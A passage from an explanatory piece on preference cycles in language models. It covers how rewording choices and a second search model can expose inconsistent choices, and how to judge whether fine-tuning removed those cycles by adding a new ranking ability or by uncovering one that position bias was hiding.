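Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and using a second model to search for problems that expose inconsistencies. Rewording would catch the alphabetical rule, since "soda" and "fizzy drink" come at different places in the alphabet, but not the model that buys only coffee.

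### Did training create the capacity?

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting a model or adjusting its internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. Fine-tuning could remove cycles in either case, by teaching the model to rank options or by removing whatever hid a ranking it already had.

The original model's success rate is one clue to whether retraining added an ability or made an existing one more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving, tasks it solves unreliably and tasks it solves reliably. A single triple can't help here, because coin tosses would usually avoid a cycle. With ten options and a choice within every pair, coin tosses would produce a complete ranking only about once in ten million attempts.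 If the original model managed this even occasionally, training probably made an existing ability more reliable. If it never did, it might have lacked the ability, or a strong position bias might have spoiled its answers every time.

Developers could tell those last two possibilities apart by training the model only to ignore the order of the options, with no penalty for cycles. If the cycles then disappeared, the model probably already had a ranking that the bias was hiding.
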